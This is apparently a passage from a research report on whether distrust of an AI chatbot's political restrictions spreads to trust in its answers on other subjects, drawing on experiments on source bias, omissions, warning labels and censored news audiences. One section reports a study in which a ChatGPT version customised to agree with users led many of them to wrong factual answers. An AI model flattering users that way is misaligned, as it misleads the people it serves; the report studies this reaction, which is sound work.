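Distrust of a person does not always spread to the AI they work with. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a human expert made errors while working with an AI. Among the 219 participants who saw the expert work with AI support, the errors lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. Participants seem to have mostly limited their distrust to the party they thought was at fault. Users of a restricted chatbot might similarly blame the government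 that wrote the rule, or the company that followed it, and think no worse of the model.

### How a restriction differs from a fault

If people treat a restriction like any other weakness, the experiments with errors give a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose a user expects a model to be right 80 per cent of the time but finds that it is right only 40 per cent of the time on Chinese politics. At 0.088 points per point of accuracy, this 40-point shortfall would lower the user's starting belief about the model's accuracy on medicine by about 3.5 points. If the user fully registered the shortfall, and the coefficient of 0.296 measured real carry-over, the fall would be about 12 points. The lower figure is more credible because it comes from the randomised comparison. The missing experiment on known restrictions would need about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting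 a fall of 3.5 points.

A restriction could easily have a smaller effect than this, because a known rule explains the bad political answers, while the only obvious explanation for the grammar errors was that the assistant was not very good. Longoni's participants made a similar allowance when they learned that the algorithms came from different contractors.

A known restriction could also have a larger effect, because it can make people doubt a model's honesty as well as its ability. Most people know that someone can be good at pictures and bad at grammar, but they are less likely to think that honesty varies by subject. A user who believes the developer trained the model to mislead them about Tiananmen may wonder what else the model is misleading them about.

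The experiments also gave people feedback that let them correct a mistaken first impression. Participants in the three-task experiment saw the correct answer after every item, and the smart-home assistants reported every failure. The transplant patient, however, cannot easily check a dose. If the Tiananmen deletion lowered her trust in DeepSeek's medical advice by five points, she might have no good evidence for judging whether that drop was too large or much too small.

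## Experiments with sources known to be biased or to leave things out

A political restriction, unlike mistakes about grammar, gives people a reason to wonder whose interests an assistant serves. They may therefore react to it more as they would to a biased or secretive person than to a faulty gauge. To test this kind of suspicion, DiGiuseppe and Robison warned Americans that ChatGPT leaned against their own political party, then measured how much it persuaded them and how much they trusted chatbots in general (*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2026).

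### A warning that ChatGPT leans the other way

The 2,144 participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs in three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

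Before the conversation, the researchers randomly divided participants into four equal groups. One group saw only a waiting screen. Another read a notice that no AI system can be perfectly neutral. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party's views, which meant left-leaning for Republicans and right-leaning for Democrats. To strengthen the warning for one of these two groups, the researchers added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the opposing party, and facts about Altman's donations and public statements.

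Participants who saw the waiting screen moved 1.20 points towards the economists on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The milder warning therefore cut persuasion by 23 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 35) and the stronger one by 28 per cent (16 to 40). After the waiting screen, 34 per cent of people gave up the belief completely, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger warning. The even-handed notice made almost no difference.

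The researchers also used another language model to compare pairs of transcripts and study how people argued. Participants who had read the stronger warning wrote more and pushed back more. They showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the arguments.

The conversation was political and so was the warning, which advised participants to watch for bias on "politically sensitive topics", so the fall in persuasion is not evidence that distrust carries over to other topics. A closer test came after the conversation, when participants reported how much they trusted chatbots like ChatGPT to give them "reliable information on topics you care about". The stronger warning lowered this trust by only 0.10 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17).

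The warning had larger effects on questions more closely tied to politics or to the conversation itself. Participants rated the chatbot's arguments 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive, were less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their political and economic opinions (0.20), and were less supportive of politicians using AI to research policy (0.24). This is roughly what one would expect if people partly confined their distrust to the subject of the warning.

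If answers to the general trust question had a standard deviation of one point on its five-point scale, the drop would be a tenth of a point, or 2.5 per cent of the scale's length. That is close to the fall of two percentage points in expected reliability that the audits seemed to justify. But the question measures carry-over imperfectly. Politics may be among the topics a participant cares about, which would exaggerate the effect on other subjects. The question also covered chatbots in general, so someone who had lost trust only in ChatGPT might have answered much as before.

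Some participants had probably heard similar claims already. Among those who saw the waiting screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A rational user should react less to a warning they already believe. The effect was somewhat smaller among Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .40).

One result suggests that people may treat bias as a general reason to distrust a source, without considering which way it would push a particular answer. Suppose a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and the chatbot then argues against rent control. The warning should make the argument more convincing, because a left-leaning source would have little reason to make it. Yet DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings still reduced persuasion after accounting for whether a participant's mistaken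 belief matched their party's position. If people do treat bias this way, they are more likely to distrust the source on unrelated subjects too.

### Bias, dishonesty and lack of knowledge

Psychologists have studied distrusted human sources for much longer. They have traditionally divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, as does *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The same article cites a meta-analysis that found source credibility changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations immediately after a message. The stronger ChatGPT warning had a smaller effect, changing participants' economic beliefs by about 0.22 standard deviations.

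The effect of distrust may not last. *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but over time they tended to separate the content from its source, and their scepticism faded. In experiments of this kind, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources can also narrow because the trusted messages lose influence. A user who reads about DeepSeek's censorship might doubt its answers for a week, then months later remember one of them but not where it came from.

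*Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* explains that more recent research treats bias as another part of credibility, separate from trustworthiness. The psychologist Laura Wallace gave Courthouse News the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Most people consider her honest but do not believe her.

Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty tested the distinction by asking 169 undergraduates to read an invented story in which one aid worker, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake news or just bias different from our own*, students who learned that Roger had a previous connection to Rutu considered him biased, but also trustworthy, expert and likable. They found his recommendation less credible because they thought he was biased.

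Bias and dishonesty also have different consequences. Wallace points out that a biased but honest source is at least useful for understanding one side of an argument. Mimikama's *Almost as unbelievable as fake news* describes another study, unpublished at the time, in which a biased source became more credible when it changed its position, but a dishonest source did not.

A numerical example shows why this makes sense. Suppose half of a government's policies worked and half failed. A biased source reports every success correctly but describes half the failures as successes. A dishonest source lies about a quarter of the policies, whether they worked or not. Both sources are right 75 per cent of the time.

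When the dishonest source says that a policy worked or failed, the listener should be 75 per cent sure that this is true. When the biased source reports a success, the listener should be only 67 per cent sure, because a third of its reported successes were really failures. But when it admits a failure, the listener can be certain. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* belongs to a line of research that likewise treats what a source says as evidence whose weight depends on the source's characteristics.

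How far distrust of a chatbot should spread depends on whether the chatbot is biased or dishonest. A chatbot that favours the Chinese government deserves less belief when it praises one of that government's policies and more when it criticises one. This bias gives users no reason to doubt its answer about the dose of a common painkiller, because no answer would favour the government. A willingness to deceive users whenever it suits the developer could affect many more subjects. If one person concludes from a restriction that the chatbot is biased and another concludes that it is dishonest, they can reasonably lose different amounts of trust in its medical advice.

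The students who doubted Roger's recommendation but still thought him honest show that people can separate a speaker's honesty from the reliability of a particular claim. Their ratings suggest they might well have believed him about something in which he had no stake.

Simply labelling a source as biased may do little to reduce trust in it. In an experiment on news articles, *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, readers gave left-leaning articles an average credibility rating of 4.86 with a label marking them as biased and 4.84 without a label. A label that placed the same articles near the political centre raised the rating to 5.19. The labels had no significant effect on the ratings of right-leaning articles.

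### Political disagreement and an unrelated skill

*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) bears more directly on whether trust carries over from one topic to another, because it measured trust in a domain unrelated to politics. American adults judged whether coloured shapes were "blaps", an invented category. Between the shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements, such as a claim that lowering the voting age would get young people interested in politics.

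After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other people. On the shape questions, they also learned whether that response was right. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements and two on 20 per cent. In each pair, one program answered 80 per cent of the shape questions correctly and the other 50 per cent, which was no better than chance.

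Participants then rated each source's competence at judging shapes from 0 to 100. In a final stage, they judged 120 new shapes and chose which of two sources to consult for each one. They believed they could earn more by performing well. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25 per cent of the time. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 97 people in the final stage of the first version and 101 in that of the second.

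| Source | Competence rating, first experiment | Competence rating, second experiment | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees on politics, accurate on shapes | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Agrees on politics, random on shapes | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Disagrees on politics, accurate on shapes | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Disagrees on politics, random on shapes | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

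Political agreement affected the competence ratings about twice as much as real competence did. In the first experiment, participants rated a source that agreed with their politics 12 or 13 points higher than an equally accurate one that disagreed. They rated an accurate source 6 or 7 points higher than one that had the same politics but guessed at random. In both experiments, they rated the like-minded source that guessed above the accurate source that disagreed with them.

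In the first experiment, participants consulted the politically like-minded source that guessed at random significantly more often than the accurate source with opposing politics (p = .038), but the difference was not significant in the second (p = .11). Political agreement also affected how they used the advice. In the first experiment, when a source that guessed at random contradicted them, they changed their answer 57 per cent of the time if they shared its politics and 42 per cent if they did not.

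Judging a person's competence by their politics can be rational, because someone who thinks their own political views are well founded may take agreement as a sign of good judgement. But these participants had seen each source judge 20 shapes. An accurate source would typically have got 16 right, and one that guessed 10. This direct evidence of accuracy should have counted for much more than agreement about the voting age.

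These results allow a rough comparison with the experiment on one assistant and three tasks. The like-minded sources agreed with participants 60 percentage points more often than the others did, and participants rated them on average 12.5 points more competent in the first experiment and 9.5 points more competent in the second. That is about 0.16 to 0.21 points of competence for each point of agreement, which falls between the estimates of 0.088 and 0.296 that Biswas and colleagues obtained for accuracy. At this rate, a 40-point shortfall on Chinese politics would lower trust in a chatbot's medical answers by six to eight points.

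This calculation generously treats political agreement as political accuracy. Marks and colleagues also had no politically neutral source, so some of the gap may reflect extra trust in like-minded sources rather than distrust of the others. Participants thought they were dealing with people, and they may be less inclined to judge a machine's other skills by its politics.

The researchers also excluded participants who could not reliably say which sources were similar to them, which removed 37 per cent of the people in the first experiment and 46 per cent in the second. The results therefore describe people who had noticed the political differences. This limitation matters less here because this report concerns users who know about a restriction. Still, many people missed a large political difference even after 80 questions designed to reveal it.

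### Omissions that people discover

A source can mislead people without saying anything false. When a knowledgeable teacher shows a child one interesting thing a toy does, the child tends to assume it does nothing else. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, explain that children expect a helpful teacher to have shown them any other functions. If the toy does have others, the children end up with a false belief.

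Gweon and Asaba also describe an earlier experiment by Gweon and colleagues (2014), in which six- and seven-year-olds watched a puppet teach another puppet about a toy. The teacher always demonstrated one function. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. Children whose teacher had left functions out rated it lower than the other children did. When the same teacher later demonstrated one function of a new toy, they also explored that toy more widely.

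This is a kind of carry-over, since an omission about one toy changed how far children relied on the teacher's demonstration of another. The children also responded sensibly, looking for what might be missing without rejecting what the teacher had shown them. A chatbot user could similarly accept the side effects an answer lists for a medicine and check elsewhere for others. However, both lessons were about toys, so the children did not have to generalise from one subject to a very different one.

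In the later experiments, Gweon and Asaba showed children everything a toy could do before the lesson began, so the children knew exactly what the teacher had left out. Six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who left something out lower than one who left nothing out, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the thorough teacher first. One possible explanation is that young children struggle to imagine a better lesson until they see one.

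An adult who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may be in a similar position. Someone who does not know about the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests cannot tell that Qwen's answer omits it. Asking a model without the restriction the same question could reveal the gap, much as the complete teacher helped the younger children.

The reason a source left something out also matters. Bassa, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017) report in *Didn't know, or didn't show?* that even preschool children consider what a teacher knew and how much the teacher omitted when judging an incomplete lesson. Adults may similarly distinguish between abstention and a restriction, since a model can only withhold information it has.

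### Silence that people do not question

The disclosure argument in the theory section assumes that people treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game. One player had private information and could reveal it or say nothing. The other had to act without knowing what the first had withheld.

The informed players behaved much as the theory predicts, revealing good news and withholding bad news. But many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. They were like a buyer in the earlier example who still expects to find some apples in the box when the seller doesn't say how many there are.

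Misplaced trust of this kind gives people a reason to withhold information. In the experiment, players decided how much to withhold based on how they expected others to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. A developer with equally accurate expectations would know that leaving something out often reduces trust only slightly. Chatbot users also seldom get the repeated feedback that might make them more suspicious.

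The players at least knew that the other side had information to share. If many people infer too little from silence they can see, omissions hidden from them are unlikely to reduce their trust.

### What a warning implies about everything else

Visible warnings create the opposite problem if people assume that anything without a warning is safe. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). About half of the participants saw notices on six of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. The other participants saw no notices.

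In the second experiment, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75 per cent of the headlines. One group saw a large "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines, and a control group saw no stamps.

| Headlines | No warnings on any headline | Warnings on some false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment: average accuracy rating, from 0 to 1** | | |
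| False, with a warning | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a warning | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a warning | 0.530 | 0.542 |
| **Second experiment: share people would consider sharing** | | |
| False, with a warning | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a warning | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a warning | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them, but also made people more inclined to believe or share headlines without warnings. Belief in those headlines rose by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect on sharing was larger, especially for false headlines without warnings.

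Bayes' rule can justify this reaction. Suppose a reader of 200 headlines expects 100 of them to be false, and knows that error-free fact-checkers have examined 75 per cent of each kind. The checkers stamp 75 false headlines, which leaves 125 unstamped. Of those, 100 are true, so the reader's belief that an unstamped headline is true should rise from 50 to 80 per cent. This increase also applies to the 25 false headlines that the checkers missed.

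Pennycook and colleagues showed that the problem goes away if fact-checkers also mark the headlines they have found to be true. In the example, 75 true headlines would then carry a "TRUE" stamp. The 50 remaining headlines would be half true and half false, so the reader would have no reason to change their mind about them. In the second experiment, a third group saw both kinds of stamp and was slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps.

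Users could make a similar mistake with a restricted chatbot and trust it more, if they assume it has screened the answers it does give. A political restriction does not screen medical answers, so those answers are like headlines that nobody has checked. Of the participants in the first headline experiment who were asked about the missing notices, 21.5 per cent thought fact-checkers had verified the headlines without one, although nobody had told them so.

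The refusal experiment by Nahar and colleagues found no sign of this effect. But it could easily have missed one as small as the change in belief about headlines, which would be about 0.045 points on their five-point scale.

Published rules could have the same effect as partial warnings. If a developer lists three topics on which it restricts its model, users may conclude that the model answers freely on all the others, which would be a mistake if it also had hidden restrictions. The experiment with two kinds of stamp suggests that developers could remedy this by also listing the topics they have tested.

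### Telling users about a model's limits

Developers can also warn people about a model's non-political weaknesses. The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues compared a warning about rotated and blurred images with other introductions to the program. Some participants saw no examples of the program's output, while others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each.

It made no difference whether people saw confident or unconfident examples. The warning affected ratings of individual predictions, but it had no significant effect on a 30-item measure of overall trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for how trusting people were to begin with. As with the ChatGPT warnings, information about a specific weakness affected specific judgements more than general trust.

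Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read beforehand. The set of cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how closely trust in individual predictions matched the program's performance, and the introductory information accounted for about 3 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of experience, because the program was more accurate on some sets than on others, and the match would therefore vary between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The sets accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the information for about 5 per cent.

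A general disclaimer may have even less effect. The even-handed notice in the ChatGPT experiment advised people to treat AI as a helpful tool and not a definitive source of truth, and the chatbot remained about as persuasive as before. The warnings that reduced persuasion named a direction of bias and suggested that it worked against the reader.

People can also discover a model's slant for themselves. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) gave 50 people a version of ChatGPT customised to agree with whatever they believed, and 50 others the standard version. Both groups answered three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question but could ignore it on the others. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used the model and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering version.

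Whether people followed the model was again a poor guide to whether they trusted it. Half of the people with the flattering model never learned the correct answers, and 16 of them followed it on all three questions. Yet 15 of those 16 said its responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and most of the 16 explained that it just agreed with them.

Many participants did not extend their distrust to other models. When Carro asked those who had used the flattering version whether they would continue to use language models, 38 per cent said they would under different conditions, such as with the standard ChatGPT. They blamed the customised version or the instructions they had given it. Users who know that DeepSeek's official app deletes answers might likewise be comfortable using a copy of the model elsewhere, although some of its restrictions come from training and would remain.

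The flattery from Carro's model was so exaggerated that people could hardly miss it. A subtler slant might have gone unnoticed and not reduced trust in the model at all. Carro also excluded 41 per cent of participants, because they had not followed the instructions or because the model had malfunctioned.

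## Studies of audiences who know their news is censored

People who live with censored news have often known about the censorship for years, whereas the people who read that ChatGPT leaned against their party had known about the supposed bias for only a few minutes when they began to argue with it. A party newspaper in a one-party state omits or distorts some political subjects, but it also prints football results and weather forecasts. Its readers have to decide whether to trust it on those other subjects, much as a DeepSeek user who has watched a political answer disappear has to decide whether to trust its answer about a medicine.

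Researchers have mostly studied how censorship affects trust in governments or in the news as a whole. None of the studies below reports how learning about an outlet's political censorship changed people's trust in that outlet on subjects it had no reason to censor. A few provide related evidence by recording what people read or asking them what they believed.

### Being told about censorship

In an online survey experiment in China, Wong and Liang (2021) found that people aware of censorship were significantly less willing to seek government help when they needed it. Wong and Liang argue that censorship signals that a government cannot solve the problem it is hiding.

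This is a kind of carry-over, from judging how the government controls information to judging its competence at other tasks. It fits the common-cause condition if the audience was right about the government's motive. A city that deletes complaints about flooding because it cannot stop the floods may well be bad at repairing roads too. This reasoning is weaker for DeepSeek's deleted Tiananmen answer, because the deletion has an obvious legal motive.

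Participants also found a news story more credible when they believed the state had censored it. A deletion is easy to notice and points to a particular story, unlike the silence that many players in the disclosure game failed to question. If chatbot users react the same way, they may believe the Tiananmen text more because it was deleted. The model wrote that text, so a deletion could lower trust in the company's service and raise trust in the model.

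*Knowing Is Disturbing* (Guo and Kostka, 2025) reports a survey of 4,507 people in mainland China in the summer of 2023. Each participant read a short story about the daily life of an invented character, Xiao Zhang, and imagined being in the same situation. Different versions of the story mentioned government censorship, surveillance, both, or neither. The censorship or surveillance could apply to everyone or single out Xiao Zhang.

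Reading about this control made people less supportive of the government's digital policies, but reading about censorship had a smaller effect than reading about surveillance. Guo and Kostka had expected this difference, partly because many people in China have already experienced censorship, while surveillance is better hidden. Bayes' rule gives the same prediction.

People's attitudes also worsened much more when they judged Xiao Zhang's situation than when they judged real policies. Guo and Kostka suggest that participants may have hidden their real opinions or found ways to justify the conditions they live with. The experiment measured support for the government's policies, not trust in what censored sources still publish. However, reactions were strongest when people felt that the control was aimed at them personally, which may matter for chatbots because a chatbot refuses a question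 the user has just typed, while a newspaper leaves the same story out of every copy.

### Seeing what was missing

People can know that censorship exists without knowing how much it hides. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, separated these two kinds of knowledge in an 18-month experiment with 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 students who already used tools to get around China's internet controls and randomly divided the others into four groups.

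Two of the groups received a free subscription to one of these tools, worth 25 dollars a month. One of those two, and one of the groups without the tool, also received four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, these students received newsletters about blocked websites and about how foreign outlets often report sensitive events differently from Chinese ones. After that, they could earn 2.50 dollars in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

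| What students received | Number of students | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 185 | Comparison group |
| Encouragement only | 328 | Almost no difference from the comparison group |
| Free access only | 313 | Almost no time spent on foreign news sites |
| Free access and encouragement | 650 | A lasting increase in foreign news reading, with changes in trust and knowledge |

Only 55 per cent of the students given free access alone activated the tool, and those who did used it for sites like Google and YouTube. Among students given both access and encouragement, the quizzes changed this but the newsletters did not. These students kept reading after the payments stopped, for an average of 3.4 minutes a week across the group. They read much more in weeks with big censored stories, such as the leak of the Panama Papers in April 2016.

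By the end, the students with both access and encouragement trusted Chinese news outlets less and foreign ones more. Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a fall of about a fifth. On average, they also correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven quiz questions about censored events. They did no better or worse than the other students on questions about events the Chinese media had covered.

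The group that received only encouragement is the most relevant to users who are told about a restriction. Its members read in newsletters that sensitive news looked different abroad, but could not open the foreign sites to check. Their beliefs about the media were indistinguishable from those of the comparison group. More than 99 per cent of students already knew about internet censorship at the start, so they learned little new from the newsletters. Students disagreed much more about how heavily the domestic media were censored, and those who read the foreign reports raised their estimates.

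By analogy, another article about DeepSeek and Tiananmen may have little effect on people who have already heard about the censorship. Comparing its answers with those of an unrestricted model over several months might affect them much more, but the experiment also suggests that few people would do this without a reason. Jennifer Pan argues in China Leadership Monitor that low demand for censored information sustains itself, because people who never look for it keep thinking they are missing nothing.

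Beyond the press, the students trusted Chinese financial institutions less and were less satisfied with the government's handling of the economy, though their satisfaction with its diplomacy did not change. The foreign articles covered wealth inequality and the censorship of economic figures, so the students may have lowered their opinion of the economy because of what they read about it, rather than because they had caught the domestic media hiding something.

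Their new pessimism did not always make their beliefs more accurate. Chen and Yang paid students for accurately predicting where the Shanghai stock index would end 2017. Students who had read foreign news predicted about 3,046, which was 261 points below the actual figure of 3,307. The others predicted about 3,363, which was 56 points too high. A single year of share prices is a weak test, but it shows that someone can learn true things about censorship and still overcorrect on a related subject.

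Most of the students also still got their news mainly from domestic websites, even though they now trusted domestic outlets less, and the students kept up with uncensored events as well as anyone else did. Chen and Yang also asked students how bias and censorship varied with the kind of event, but their results on trust cover domestic outlets as a whole, so it is unclear whether the students trusted these outlets less on ordinary subjects.

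### Viewers who could check the news

East Germany provides evidence from outside a university. Loughborough University's *TV in the GDR* explains that state television was heavily censored, but most of the population could also receive uncensored West German channels. People in some areas, including the far north-east, could not.

Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, used differences in access to West German television to study the weeks before the revolution of 1989, when many East Germans were leaving the country and state news was misreporting the crisis. They compared 17,551 approval ratings from weekly surveys on the state media with the daily content of West German news. Approval fell where people could receive West German television and see that the two accounts conflicted. If censorship itself had annoyed everyone equally, approval should have fallen by similar amounts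 everywhere.

As an invented example, suppose that approval fell by 12 points in places with reception and by 4 points in places without it. The 4 points would reflect things that affected the whole country, such as the general political mood, and the other 8 would be the estimated effect of access to West German news. Part of that effect may have a cause other than the exposure of censorship, because West German news also reported the exodus itself. Some viewers may have approved less of the state's news because they were angry about the condition of the country.

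The result supports the distinction between open and hidden restrictions. People in areas with and without a second news source received the same misleading news, but those with a second source reacted far more strongly. Gläßel and Paula conclude that governments have good reason to disguise their censorship, and suggest that this may be why China censors less than it could.

They also warn that accusations of censorship can harm honest newspapers. A serious newspaper sometimes holds back a story it cannot confirm, and this looks much like suppression to a suspicious reader. A chatbot that declines to answer because it lacks good information could lose trust in the same way if users assume someone has ordered it to stay silent.

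### The uncensored pages

The best evidence on subjects that governments don't censor comes from Russia. In *Demand for Online News under Government Control*, Simonov and Rao (2021) studied the browsing records of about 285,000 people who visited 48 Russian-language news sites between November 2013 and April 2015. They also analysed 3.9 million articles and found that government-controlled sites differed from independent ones mainly in publishing less about protests, opposition and corruption, and in describing the crisis in Ukraine in pro-government terms.

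Simonov and Rao used daily changes in the amount of sensitive news to separate the effect of a site's political slant from readers' other reasons for choosing it. On days with little sensitive news, slant hardly matters, so people's choices show how much they like a site for other reasons. If readers switch to independent sites when there is a lot of sensitive news, they probably dislike the slant of the sites they left.

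About 55 per cent of readers preferred less pro-government language about Ukraine, yet 88 per cent had a stronger lasting preference for the controlled sites than for the independent ones. Simonov and Rao estimate that the controlled sites lost 15 per cent of their market share because of their slant, and would have lost 54 per cent without this lasting preference. On days with no sensitive news, the controlled sites' market share was a third larger than that of the independent sites.

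This pattern resembles component-specific trust, because readers went elsewhere for subjects on which the controlled sites were slanted and came back for the rest. But it is evidence about reliance rather than trust, since many people reached the controlled sites through links from Yandex News, Russia's largest news aggregator, and clicking on a link requires little trust. The method could also miss some carry-over of distrust from political news to other subjects. If years of slanted political news had made readers doubt everything a site reported, the data would show a weaker lasting preference for the site, which Simonov and Rao could not trace to the slant.

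Some readers who came to the site for uncensored stories, such as celebrity news, went on to read its political coverage. Similarly, someone who uses a restricted chatbot for programming might also ask it about politics simply because it is already open.

*The totalitarian destruction of the public sphere?* (Fiedler and Meyen, 2015) draws on interviews conducted between 2000 and 2002 with 100 former East German citizens about how they had used the media in the 1980s. None said they had trusted the East German media, even those who still defended the party's media policy. One nursery school teacher mocked the endless success stories. Fiedler and Meyen report that such stories left people unable to believe even critical reports about life in West Germany. Many also distrusted the West German media.

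Yet many people read these newspapers. Three in four households subscribed to a local party paper, and the state could never print enough copies to meet demand. A school director cut out facts and reports to use in his lessons. A church minister read *Neues Deutschland*, the party's national paper, to learn how officials interpreted events and what they left out.

This looks like system-wide distrust combined with selective reliance. The distrust may have been narrower than it sounds, because the party also had a strong interest in misleading people about West German life. A teacher who used the paper's statistics in class presumably believed some of them, or at least thought them safe to repeat. The interviews took place more than ten years after the state collapsed, when few people would have wanted to admit they had believed its newspapers. Fiedler and Meyen chose the participants for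 variety, so the interviews cannot show how common each attitude was.

Viewing figures are also hard to interpret. *East Germans allowed to see West's TV*, a Reuters report from 1984, quotes a television source who said that national programmes, including a costly drama about the life of Martin Luther, often drew less than 10 per cent of the audience. Distrust of the news might have put people off the drama, but many could also watch West German entertainment and may have preferred it.

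State news was often the only source of practical information. Monck's *What we get from the news…* reproduces a passage from an interview study by Michael Meyen and Katja Schwer in which a worker explains why she watched East German news. "The West did not know anything about the East", she said, and she had to cope with daily life where she was. She relied on the state's news because no other news covered her life, so her reliance is weak evidence of how honest she thought it was.

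### Trust during a crisis

There is some evidence from China that a public emergency can make people turn to state media and trust it over foreign news, even though they know the government controls what it reports. They may reasonably think that a government will lie about its own mistakes but still be the best source on which streets it has closed.

East German viewers also returned to state news in a crisis. The audience for the main state news programme, *Aktuelle Kamera*, reached about 60 per cent in late 1989, according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. The agency attributes this partly to a change in the programme's reporting. Interest in news had also risen sharply, so the figure does not prove that trust had recovered, but years of distrust evidently didn't stop people from watching the programme again.

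Distrust can be harmful when the censored source is telling the truth. Sheen, Tung and Wu (2021), in *Citizen journalism reduces the credibility deficit of authoritarian government in risk communication*, describe how people hoarded food when China closed off Wuhan in January 2020, even though officials promised there would be enough. Local authorities had earlier silenced doctors who warned about the new virus, so residents had reason to doubt official statements on a closely related subject.

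In February 2020, Sheen and colleagues showed 1,016 people in Hong Kong a real government press release about Wuhan's food supplies. Half then saw pictures of a well-stocked supermarket from the *People's Daily*, a party newspaper. The others saw similar pictures from Chen Qiushi, a citizen journalist whom many considered independent. Participants rated the press release's credibility from 0 to 100, and those who saw Chen's pictures rated it higher. The effect was especially strong among people who had taken part in the 2019 protests and among supporters of media freedom in China.

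People who distrusted the government most were therefore still willing to believe it when someone outside its control agreed. Users of a restricted chatbot might likewise accept a medical answer if it linked to a hospital's advice. The experiment had no group that saw the press release alone, so it does not show whether Chen's report raised trust, the *People's Daily* report lowered it, or both.

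### When censorship seems normal

The scope of censorship may affect how people understand it. In *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes*, Yang (2024) analysed about 28 million censored social media posts from China and found that censors also remove a large amount of non-political content. In two survey experiments, he found that removing non-political content made the public more supportive of censorship. Yang argues that people come to see censorship as an ordinary part of running the internet rather than as repression.

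This could be a reasonable inference about motives, as a hypothetical example shows. If censors delete only political criticism, anyone who notices a missing post can be certain why it was deleted. If seven in ten deleted posts are gossip or obscene jokes, there is only a 30 per cent chance that the post was deleted for political reasons.

Similarly, a user who has seen a chatbot refuse to write a sexual story, name a private individual or explain how to pick a lock may assume that it avoids Tiananmen out of the same general caution. The extra refusals would then protect the developer from suspicion, but they would not make the remaining answers more reliable, and a wider set of restrictions is more likely to affect something the user needs to know.

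Yang also found that people who take part in censorship support it more. Users who report bad answers to a developer may likewise become more accepting of its restrictions, though nobody seems to have tested this. Both of his findings concern support for censorship rather than trust in censored sources. A person can approve of a rule and still discount what a source says under it, as many people do with advertisements.

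How a platform censors may also matter. One hypothesis, from a conference talk summarised on the website Snurb, is that users may find a direct notice of censorship fair but consider it unfair when a platform hides their posts without telling them. If this is right, developers would have some reason to prefer open restrictions to hidden ones.

### How far the parallel holds

A state has power over people that a software company lacks, because citizens depend on it for police, courts and hospitals and may be afraid to criticise it. When Chen and Yang's students lost trust in the government, they were judging how it ruled them as well as what its newspapers printed, so their loss of trust is a poor guide to how much trust a chatbot would lose. Fear may have distorted the students' answers less than one might expect. When asked directly, 69 per cent said they did not completely trust the central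 government, and a method that concealed individual answers gave an estimate of 70 per cent.

Companies are also less separate from the state in China than elsewhere. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* describes how the law makes internet companies monitor what their users write. As early as 1996, the founder of one company said that if discussions on her platform became too political, "I cut them off." People who use a Chinese chatbot can therefore blame the government, the company or both.

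Chatbot users usually have more alternatives than the East German worker did. Someone who doubts DeepSeek can open another chatbot within a minute, so distrust should affect reliance more quickly. But the Beijing students with free access to foreign news rarely read it, which suggests that a good alternative is not enough if people see no need for one. Alternatives can also disappear. According to Simonov's more recent estimates, reported by Columbia Business School, independent media are now largely censored on Russian news websites, so readers today mostly lack the choice that the readers he studied in 2013 to 2015 had.

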